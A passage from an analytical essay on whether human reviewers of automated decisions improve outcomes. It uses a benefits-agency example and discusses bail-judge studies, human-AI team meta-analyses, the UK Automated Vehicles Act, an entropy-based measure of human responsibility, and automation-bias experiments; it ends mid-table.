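The view can still hold the official accountable for some failures. Green thinks reviewers should keep some accountability, but that it should depend on whether the agency should have been using the system and whether reviewers could reasonably do what the agency asked. Wagner cites a European aviation regulation that calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff do not face punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. By that standard, the official would not be punished for missing the cleaner's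 double report in a forty-second review, but she could be punished if she had a free afternoon and approved the whole batch without opening a file.

Some cases involve both a careless person and a badly designed job. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Elish reports that the software failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off. The driver did not brake in time, and she may have been looking at her phone. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. But even if she was looking at her phone, that would not reduce Uber's responsibility for switching off the automatic braking and relying on a person to stay alert for rare emergencies.

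A weak reviewer may also catch gross errors. A hurried official could notice that the software recommended stopping payments to all 1,000 claimants, or that it recorded a cleaner's income as a million a month. An automatic check could catch both more cheaply, but only if somebody had anticipated those errors. If the official saves two people in a batch of 200 from a wrongful stop, her review has a real effect on those two.

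She may not keep catching such errors, though. Spatola reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious mistakes. The agency would have to keep counting the errors she catches, because she might catch fewer in the twelfth month than in the first. If she catches enough to justify her role, the agency can keep her without claiming that she personally decided the other 198 cases.

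Green's alternative could fail in a similar way, because a city council that approves a long technical report without reading it is also a weak reviewer. He also admits that nobody has worked out how to get robust public participation in these decisions. But a council can refuse the whole system, and its members have to answer to voters if they approve a bad one.

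## The view that review should end where it does not improve decisions

A reviewer who can be held to account may still make decisions worse. The third view therefore judges human review by its effect on decisions. On this view, the benefits agency should keep its official if she improves its decisions. If she makes them worse, the agency should stop having her review files and establish in advance that the agency or the provider is accountable for mistakes.

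Suppose the software recommends stopping payments to 200 claimants, 10 of whom qualify for them. The official who reviews the recommendations reverses 20, correctly for four claimants and wrongly for 16. The software alone would have made 10 mistakes. With her review, the agency makes 22, because six claimants wrongly lose their payments and 16 keep getting money they are not owed. Her mistakes are easy to overlook, since none of the 16 will complain and the agency can cite the other four as proof that review works.

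The reviewer also causes delay. When the software recommends starting a payment, approval review leaves a new claimant without money until the reviewer signs. She may be inconsistent, giving two claimants with identical records different results because she read one file on Monday morning and the other late on Friday. The agency could instead spend her salary on testing the software or hearing appeals.

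Assigning responsibility in advance is meant to ensure that someone is still accountable once the human reviewer has gone. An agency that knows it must repay and compensate every claimant it wrongly cuts off has a reason to test the software on duplicate wage reports before buying it. Claimants would have to show only that the decision was wrong, without proving who was careless. The agency could recover some of the cost from the provider under their contract.

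### Sixty-two bail judges

The argument depends on whether reviewers make decisions worse, and some of the most detailed evidence comes from an American bail court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases in which 62 judges decided whether to release a defendant before trial. The cases came from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A points system turns facts such as age and earlier arrests into risk scores and recommends release or detention. The judges usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

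A strict judge releases only the defendants she thinks safest, so few of them may miss court or be rearrested even if she judges risk poorly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 the algorithm scored as lowest risk would have missed court or been rearrested.

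But she had jailed some of those 80, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, which allowed the researchers to estimate these missing outcomes. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases show how such defendants behave when free. For each judge, the researchers plotted the defendants' misconduct rate against the release rate. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different cut-offs on the risk score.

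An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The second figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points against 6 for the first. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. They did not override it less often than the others, and their experience, politics and legal training did not set them apart. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. The difference seems to have come from how judges used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic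 factors such as race. Weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had allegedly committed a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

A court could in principle leave discretion to its best judges and restrict the others. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. But Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. The benefits agency would find it even harder to rate an individual official.

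Putting more pressure on the reviewer may not help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges became much more likely just before a re-election vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but defendants' misconduct changed little. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the decision goes wrong. Rahwan hoped that a person with something to lose would try to prevent harm, but that person may try to protect themselves instead. This is a reason to place responsibility on the organisation.

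Results from other courts are less favourable to software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them. In a further analysis, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judges because it recommended cash bail too readily. A court using that tool would have had no good reason to remove its judges.

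### Two tasks, one AI

Laboratory experiments can avoid the missing-outcomes problem because the researchers know the right answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in approval review.

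The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with an average g of –0.23 (95% confidence interval –0.39 to –0.07).

The second result depends heavily on who was stronger. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone beat people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = –0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with these accuracy rates:

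| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, the benefits agency could have its official and the software judge the same files separately, then check both sets of judgments against the findings of a thorough investigation. If the software did better, the official's review would probably reduce accuracy, and the agency could give her a different part of the work. However, only three of the experiments divided a task between people and AI in advance, too few to show whether this helps.

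Newer models have not removed the gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, extracting 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = –0.35). The second figure comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to –0.20 without the outliers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed work, so the newest models are probably missing.

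The experiments may also underestimate what reviewers can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback, they did worse (g = –0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger where the AI also explained its output. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

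This is a reason to try feedback before removing a reviewer. The agency could tell its official each month which of her reversals were mistaken. A bail judge could get only partial feedback, because she can learn which of the defendants she released missed court but not which of those she jailed would have turned up.

### When the driver stops watching

Removing a reviewer raises the question of who should be accountable instead. The UK Parliament settled much of this for self-driving cars in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act lets a minister authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car that needs someone to watch the road does not qualify, so its driver gets no immunity.

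In an authorised car that is driving itself, the person in a position to take control is the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, but she is still responsible for several other things.

| What happens | Position of the user-in-charge |
|---|---|
| The car speeds or fails to signal while driving itself | Immune |
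| She is drunk or has no licence | No immunity, because the offence concerns her condition or qualifications |
| The car asks her to take over and she misses the deadline | Immunity ends, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her not responding |
| She walks away from an illegally parked car | No immunity |
| The car uses a toll road without payment | No immunity |
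| She tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't | No immunity |

If she relies on the immunity in court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that her time to take over had not run out. The handover rules partly protect her from becoming a moral crumple zone. The minister must set requirements designed to give her enough time to take control and to make the car cope safely if she doesn't. The pilots of Flight 447, by contrast, had to take over as soon as the autopilot disconnected.

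A company called the authorised self-driving entity takes on general responsibility for keeping the car fit to drive itself. It must be competent, of good financial standing and named on a public register. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the minister can suspend or withdraw the company's authorisation. According to the law firm Ashfords, companies can also face fines, orders to provide redress and, in some cases where false safety information leads to death or serious injury, criminal liability. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators, who must detect and respond to problems. A separate Act of 2018 confirmed the role of insurers in compensating victims, according to another law firm, Shoosmiths.

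The driver therefore loses much of her criminal liability, and the company, instead of simply inheriting it, takes on duties that a regulator can enforce.

These provisions do not yet protect anyone. Nobody can be a user-in-charge without an authorised vehicle, and the official text, updated to 12 June 2026, still listed the authorisation scheme as not yet in force. Carrilho, writing on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for implementation.

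The Act covers vehicles, while other UK rules govern automated decisions about people. But it shows that a benefits agency could not responsibly remove its official just by abolishing her post. Somebody would also have to test the software first, a named organisation with enough money would have to answer for it, and a regulator would need the power to switch it off.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

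A wrongful benefit stop is harder to notice than a car crash because it can look like a correct decision. If the cleaner doesn't appeal, the agency's records may show only that it stopped paying someone who earned too much. If the official wrongly lets another claimant keep his money, a later audit may find the overpayment. The agency would then see more of the official's mistakes than of the software's, and might remove her for that reason.

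Angelova and colleagues show how much missing outcomes can matter. Without the near-random assignment of cases, they would have had to guess how every jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Under the most and least favourable guesses, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. Their estimate of 90% relies on extrapolating correctly, although a more cautious method still gave at least 87%. Few agencies assign cases at random, and if the most experienced official gets the hardest cases, she may look worse than a beginner.

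Even the outcomes researchers can see may be inaccurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that many crimes go unreported and that arrest figures depend partly on police resources. They have more confidence in studies that predict missed court dates, which courts can record directly.

Supporters of removal can reply that an organisation can often collect the missing evidence. The agency could choose 50 recommended stops at random, keep paying those claimants for a month, and have an investigator check their wages with their employers. This would cost little compared with years of unnecessary review or wrongful stops. A court can't release dangerous defendants as an experiment, but it can assign cases to judges at random. Researchers have tested reduced human review in a randomised mammography trial. If an agency could run such a test at little cost but chooses not to, it has a weak case for removing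 its official on grounds of accuracy.

### One faulty rule

The software's ten mistakes may all come from the same fault, while the official's are likely to be scattered among many kinds of claimant. If a cleaning company reports everyone's wages twice, all its staff on benefits could lose their payments on the same day, and again the next month. An overall accuracy rate of 95% would not show this pattern. A reviewer with time to read payslips might notice it after the third cleaner's case and phone the company.

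The usual reply is that a repeated mistake is easier to correct. One change to the code would protect every cleaner, whereas a court has no comparable way to correct a judge who puts too much weight on out-of-state addresses. This is an advantage, but somebody has to discover the fault first. An agency that stops reviewing individual files would have to look for patterns instead, for example by counting the stops for each employer and investigating any sudden rise.

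It would also need the power to stop the software while it investigated. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, one authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, and the minister can suspend that authorisation while looking into a suspected fault.

### How bad is a wrongful stop?

The official who raised the number of mistakes from 10 to 22 prevented four wrongful stops but added 16 overpayments. She improved the agency's decisions if a wrongful stop is more than four times as bad as an overpayment, and made them worse if it is less than that. Someone who can't pay his rent after a wrongful stop may think it is far more than four times as bad, but an accuracy test can't determine how much worse it is.

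Bail raises the same problem, because a court has to decide how much crime it would accept to keep a harmless person out of jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of the judges in another set of bail cases made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's clearly improved results where they made such mistakes, but whether replacing all their decisions was an improvement depended on how one weighed the different harms.

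Angelova and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that their weaker judges were pursuing other goals. Weighting offences by their cost to society hardly changed the results, and judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. But these judges had only one lawful aim, whereas a judge passing sentence also considers what punishment the offender deserves, so a sentence that departs from a risk score is not necessarily a mistake.

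Supporters of removal can answer that the organisation should choose its values openly and build them into the system. If the agency decides that a wrongful stop is four times as bad as an overpayment, the software should recommend a stop only when the stop is more than 80% likely to be right. Claimants and politicians can argue about that figure in public, which they can't easily do with an official's private sense of fairness.

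Ending human review works less well where the rules call for judgment. A claimant may keep his benefit despite missing a deadline if he had a good reason, and no programmer can list every good reason in advance. The agency could let the software stop payments when tax records and a payslip both show that someone earns too much, and have an official decide cases involving missed deadlines.

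## Measuring how much of a decision is the system's

All three views depend on how much the official's review changes the agency's decisions, so her supporters and critics both need a way to measure her influence.

### Entropy and the human share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a score between 0 and 1 for the human's share of causal responsibility for a decision. The score does not determine who deserves blame or who has to pay.

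The score uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a result is before anyone looks it up. If the agency continued every payment, each claimant's result would be certain and the entropy would be 0. If it stopped half of all payments, the entropy would be 1 bit, the maximum for two possible results. If it stops 15% of payments, a guess of "continued" is right 85% of the time, and the entropy is 0.61 bits.

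Now suppose the person guessing can see the software's recommendation first. The more closely the official follows the software, the less uncertainty remains. Douer and Meyer attribute whatever remains to the human, and divide it by the original uncertainty:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Y is the system's output and Z is the final decision. H(Z) is the entropy of the final decisions, and H(Z|Y) is the average entropy that remains once the output is known. The share H(Z|Y)/H(Z) is 0 when the output determines every decision and 1 when knowing the output doesn't help predict the decision.

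The score describes a long run of decisions. Douer and Meyer assume that the official, the software and the mix of files behave the same way throughout the run (stationarity), and that a long enough record shows their typical behaviour (ergodicity). Whoever calculates the score must also know how often each of the software's outputs occurs with each decision. If the official is still learning the job, or gets more tired as the year goes on, a single figure for the year will be misleading. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score repeatedly, or only for periods in which performance has settled.

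### The benefits agency's score

With no review, the software's recommendation is the decision, so the official's share is 0. A reviewer who always agrees also scores 0.

Suppose instead that the official reviews the 200 recommended stops and reverses 50, while the other 800 payments continue without review. The agency then stops 150 payments out of 1,000. For two possible results, one of which has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The calculation has four steps:

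1. Before anyone sees the recommendation, the chance of a stop is 0.15. H(Z) = −0.15 log₂ 0.15 − 0.85 log₂ 0.85 = 0.411 + 0.199 = 0.610.
2. Among the 200 recommended stops, the official stops 150, or 0.75. The entropy there is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.311 + 0.500 = 0.811. Among the other 800 it is 0, because all of those payments continue.
3. The first group contains a fifth of the files, so H(Z|Y) = 0.2 × 0.811 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.162.
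4. The human share is 0.162 / 0.610, or about 0.27.

The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| What the official does | Payments stopped | Uncertainty about the result (bits) | Uncertainty left after seeing the recommendation (bits) | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees, or has no role | 200 | 0.722 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses 6 of the 200 | 194 | 0.710 | 0.039 | 0.05 |
| Reverses 50 of the 200 | 150 | 0.610 | 0.162 | 0.27 |
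| Reverses 50 of the 200 and stops 40 of the other 800 | 190 | 0.701 | 0.391 | 0.56 |

The score reflects how well the software's output predicts the results, so a share of 0.27 does not mean that she decided 27% of the cases. She reversed 25% of the recommended stops, or 5% of the whole batch. The last row is much higher than the one above it because she can also stop payments that the software would have continued, so a claimant whose file the software passed can no longer be sure of being paid.

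### Influence without accuracy

Suppose 40 of the 200 recommended stops are wrong, and the official's 50 reversals include 30 of the wrong ones and 20 right ones. That leaves 30 errors, down from the software's 40: ten wrongful stops she missed and 20 overpayments she caused. Another official who reverses 50 of the 200 at random will, on average, pick ten wrong recommendations and 40 right ones, leaving about 70 errors. Both officials have a share of 0.27, even though the first reduces the number of errors and the second greatly increases it.

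*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats their ability to tell one case from another as a separate source of gains and losses. Under this definition, the two officials rely on the software equally, but only the first can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

The score gives stranger results at the extremes. An official who ignored the software and tossed a coin for each of the 1,000 files would have a share of about 1. A tired reviewer's inconsistency also counts as human influence. An official who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would have a share of 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict every result.

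### A small share with the last word

Douer and Meyer applied their model to an imaginary weapon that identifies targets and leaves the final choice to an operator. Although the operator can stop any attack the weapon proposes and order one it does not, her share of the decision is often low. It depends mainly on how well she and the weapon can each tell a target from something that resembles one (their detection sensitivity). When the weapon's sensitivity is more than twice hers, her share falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to 0. Her share is 40–60% when the two are equally good. It is 60–80% when they are equally poor, because a poor system gives her little reason to change her mind.

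These figures assume a rational operator who knows how accurate the weapon is and whose evidence differs from the weapon's. Her share of the decision is small because she is right to follow a much better system, so the result is not evidence that she is lazy or under pressure. It does count against requiring a human decision and assuming that the human will influence the outcome. Douer and Meyer therefore call broad promises to keep a human in the loop misleading.

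They also found that the operator's share rises if she and the designers want different things. An operator who considers a false attack much worse than the designers do should overrule even a very accurate weapon more often. The same would apply to a benefits official who thinks wrongly stopping benefits is worse than the provider's engineers assumed.

This model gives approval review and veto review the same score because it leaves out time. It assumes that the operator reaches a decision on every case, so it does not account for what happens to 200 files when the official is ill for a week.

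*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory test of the model in which 60 students played quality inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept or reject it. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, and the researchers made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap. A red or green square showed a classification system's result. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right about 69% of the time and one that was right about 87% of the time. The researchers calculated each student's share from the decisions.

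| Students' task | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students made every final decision, but those doing the harder task with the more accurate system had a share of less than half. That was still nearly four times what the model predicted, and the larger share made their decisions worse. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better by looking only at the coloured square.

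The setting was much more favorable to the model than an office would be. The students did one simple task and learned after each item whether they had been right, whereas the benefits official may never learn what happened to a claimant whose payments she stopped.

### Two officials who reverse six files

A reviewer who reverses six of 200 recommendations has an override rate of 3%. She may be rubber-stamping the recommendations, as Wagner describes, or she may be a careful official with very good software. The entropy score is 0.05 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

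A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much a judge's decisions can agree with a tool's recommendations without being influenced by them. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial of a bail tool in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review it. Court staff calculated the tool's recommendation for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The odd-numbered cases show what the judge decided without it.

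According to the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases where the recommendation was hidden and 75.5% of cases where the judge could see it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for recommendations the judge saw, but in these counts that is the rate for hidden ones. Someone who had only the visible cases might have credited the tool with three-quarters of the judge's decisions, although most of those would have matched its recommendation anyway.

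The same counts show a weakness in the entropy score. A hidden recommendation cannot influence the judge, so a pure measure of influence would give the judge a share of 1. Douer and Meyer's formula gives about 0.91 for the hidden cases and 0.83 for the visible ones. The first figure is below 1 because the judge and the tool tended to agree anyway. Both probably respond to some of the same facts about an arrested person. Douer and Meyer describe their score as the human's *unique* contribution, and the result may be acceptable if the score is read that way. But an agency that treated the score as a measure of influence would credit its software with agreement it did not cause.

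### Comparing decisions with unaided judgment

A better test compares the official's decisions with her unaided judgment. Suppose she would stop payment to 120 of the 200 claimants without seeing the recommendations, but stops payment to 194 after seeing them. The difference, 74, is the minimum number of decisions that the recommendations changed. The number is higher if they also led her to continue some payments she would have stopped. If that happened with five claimants, the recommendations must also have led her to stop payment to 79 others to reach 194, so they changed 84 decisions in all.

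In Dane County, the judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases without the tool's recommendation and 26% with it. This small overall difference hides two larger ones that nearly cancelled out. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. Where the tool recommended release without payment, the judge required cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% after seeing it. An organisation should therefore make a separate comparison for each kind of recommendation.

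*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two fractions that together show how reviewers differ. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed her decision to match. The official agrees with the software in 194 of 200 cases, or 97%. She would have disagreed in 80 cases and switches in 74 of them, or 92.5%. A colleague who would have stopped the same 194 payments unaided also has an agreement fraction of 97%, but her switch fraction is 0% because she kept her decision in all six cases where she disagreed.

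The system's influence cannot be measured for the 120 claimants whose payments the official would have stopped anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision and the advice are the same. The recommendation may have made the official faster or more confident, but she would have made the same decision if she had ignored it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) likewise warns that agreement with an AI system does not reveal how its advice influenced the person.

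The 80 disagreements can also show whether the influence was good. Suppose the official was right in 30 of them and the software in 50, with these results:

| Who was right at first | Official keeps her decision | Official switches to the software's |
|---|---|---|
| The official (30 files) | 6 | 24 |
| The software (50 files) | 0 | 50 |

The software prevented 50 overpayments but caused 24 wrongful stops that she would have avoided on her own. Her errors fell from 60 to 34, so the agency may be pleased. But if the cleaner is one of the 24, he lost his money because of the recommendation, and the agency could not have learned this from an override rate of 3%.

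### Hiding the recommendation

An agency needs a way to find out what its official would have decided unaided. Asking her is unreliable because people tend to underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) cites earlier research with this finding, although the students in Douer and Meyer's experiment judged their own contribution fairly well.

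Researchers often ask for a decision, show the AI's advice and then ask again about the same file, so that they can see which decisions changed. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with more than one step. However, an official who has to answer before seeing the advice may read the file more carefully, or may defend her first answer afterwards. The test then measures the effect of advice in a procedure that the agency does not normally use. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, who may not behave like experienced officials.

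The other method is to hide the recommendation in a random sample of files. The benefits agency could do it as follows:

1. The software processes every file as usual and stores its recommendation, including those that the official will not see. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment.
2. A random draw picks 100 of the 200 recommended stops. The official receives those files without the recommendation.
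3. The agency mixes in some of the other 800 files, also without recommendations. Otherwise she could work out what the software wanted from the fact that the file had reached her.
4. She decides each file from the wage records, and the agency compares how many payments she stops in the two groups of 100.

With 100 files in each group, if she stops 60 where the recommendation is hidden and 97 where she can see it, the difference is 37 percentage points, or 74 decisions in a batch of 200. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 54 to 94 changed decisions. If the agency repeated the test on ten such batches and got the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 68 to 80 per batch.

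The test requires extra staff time because reading wage records takes longer than reading a summary. It also leaves to chance which kind of mistake a claimant risks. With the invented figures above, the official would make about five wrongful stops and 25 overpayments in the 100 files without a recommendation, against 17 wrongful stops and no overpayments in the other 100. The agency could avoid affecting claimants by giving copies of decided files to a second official, but she might take less care because her answers would have no effect.

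### When the test changes the reviewer

A person may treat recommendations differently if she sees them on only half her files instead of all of them. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who wants to be consistent may ignore a tool that is only sometimes available. Suppose the benefits official would follow 92.5% of the recommendations she disagreed with if she saw all of them, but only 72.5% if she saw half. The test would then show 58 changed decisions in a batch of 200, although the software changes 74 in normal use.

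The test can also overstate the software's usual influence. If an official gets tired of warnings, hiding half of them may make her take the rest more seriously. In simulations with the Dane County data, Raji and Liu found that changing how often each judge saw the tool could alter its estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. The simulated judges behaved as the model required, so the results show how large the problem might be, but not whether the real judge behaved that way. Imai and colleagues had looked for effects of one case on another and found none. Raji and Liu reply that this check only rearranged the order of cases, so it could not detect a judge's response to seeing the tool half the time.

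One approach is to randomise by reviewer, so that some people always see the system's recommendations and others never do. Wang and Baiocchi add reviewers who start or stop seeing them at different dates. Researchers can then compare reviewers who have just lost the recommendations with those who never had them, to check whether long use has changed their unaided judgment. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

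An agency with only one official cannot randomise by reviewer. It could hide the recommendations for whole weeks at a time, which would be closer to working without the software. But it would need enough weeks to rule out other explanations for a change in the decisions, such as a rush of difficult files in January.

### The share of one decision

These methods give averages, but the cleaner will want to know about his own file. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, acknowledge that the entropy score cannot be calculated for a single event, because one decision does not show how often the official would have decided otherwise. They propose two other measures for such cases.

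The first measure is how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. It compares the probabilities the official should have assigned given all the information with those supported by the system's information alone and those supported by hers alone. Her contribution is 0 if she saw only the software's summary of the cleaner's file, and higher if she also read his payslip and it changed the probabilities she should have assigned.

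The second measure is how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It equals 1 if she chose the action with the best expected result and falls towards 0 as the alternatives look better. An official whose screen showed only high earnings might score 1 for stopping the cleaner's payments, even though the decision was wrong.

Together, the two results would support a claim by her that she had added nothing and had no reason to object. But an investigator would have to estimate how likely an error looked from her screen and put a value on a wrongful stop, and the second score can change considerably with that value. The first measure also assumes that she combined her information rationally, so it is a benchmark for what she should have contributed and can't show what she was thinking when she signed.

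## How often reviewers correct the system

If the official's screen showed only high earnings, she had no reason to question the cleaner's stop. If his payslip was one click away, she might have opened it and overruled the software, but researchers can't tell from an override rate whether she would have. To find out, they need cases in which they already know that the system was wrong. They can plant errors in an experiment or wait for a real system to break down.

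### Eighty students and an unreliable monitor

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment of the first kind. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. The 100 events were spread over eight runs of about eight minutes each. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

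The monitor failed 12 times. Six times it did not announce an event, and the other six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

| | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the monitor failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
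| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the monitor missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, which students followed 65% of the time. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students with the monitor did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the monitor was right and lost about six on the 12 where it was wrong. Aviation Today (2000) still described the results as cause for alarm about cockpit design. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the 12 events are, because one missed engine fire could outweigh many correct responses.

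The experiment is more troubling for anyone who relies on a reviewer as a safeguard. The students followed most of the monitor's wrong instructions, even though they could see the correct information, knew it was reliable, and were free to ignore the monitor. However, they were taking part for course credit, and no real aircraft was at risk.

### Where people look

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute such results to limited attention. They found that people monitor automation poorly when they are multitasking and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They argue that automation bias depends partly on the same process. Someone busy with a joystick, for example, puts less effort into checking the gauges because an automated system is already monitoring them.

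On this account, a reviewer who approves a wrong output has often not looked at the evidence, rather than weighed it and concluded that the output was right. Skipping the evidence can be sensible when a system is reliable, because most checks find no error, but the reviewer can't tell in advance which checks will find one.

Eye-tracking gives some support to this explanation. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists reading breast X-rays found a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when an AI system wrongly indicated no cancer. They also looked at those cases less often and for less time.

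Skitka's students still made errors with the monitor even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who believed that it often gave bad instructions made fewer errors, while those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges made more. These are correlations among 39 students who answered a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have been explaining errors they had already noticed.

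People's memories of what they checked don't help much either. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that they often remembered seeing cues that had not been there. The benefits official may sincerely tell a tribunal that she looked at the cleaner's payslip when she only expected it to match her screen.

### Twenty-seven radiologists

Professionals may be harder to mislead than students, because they know what a mistake looks like. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who used standard categories to rate how suspicious the findings in mammograms were. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

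| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
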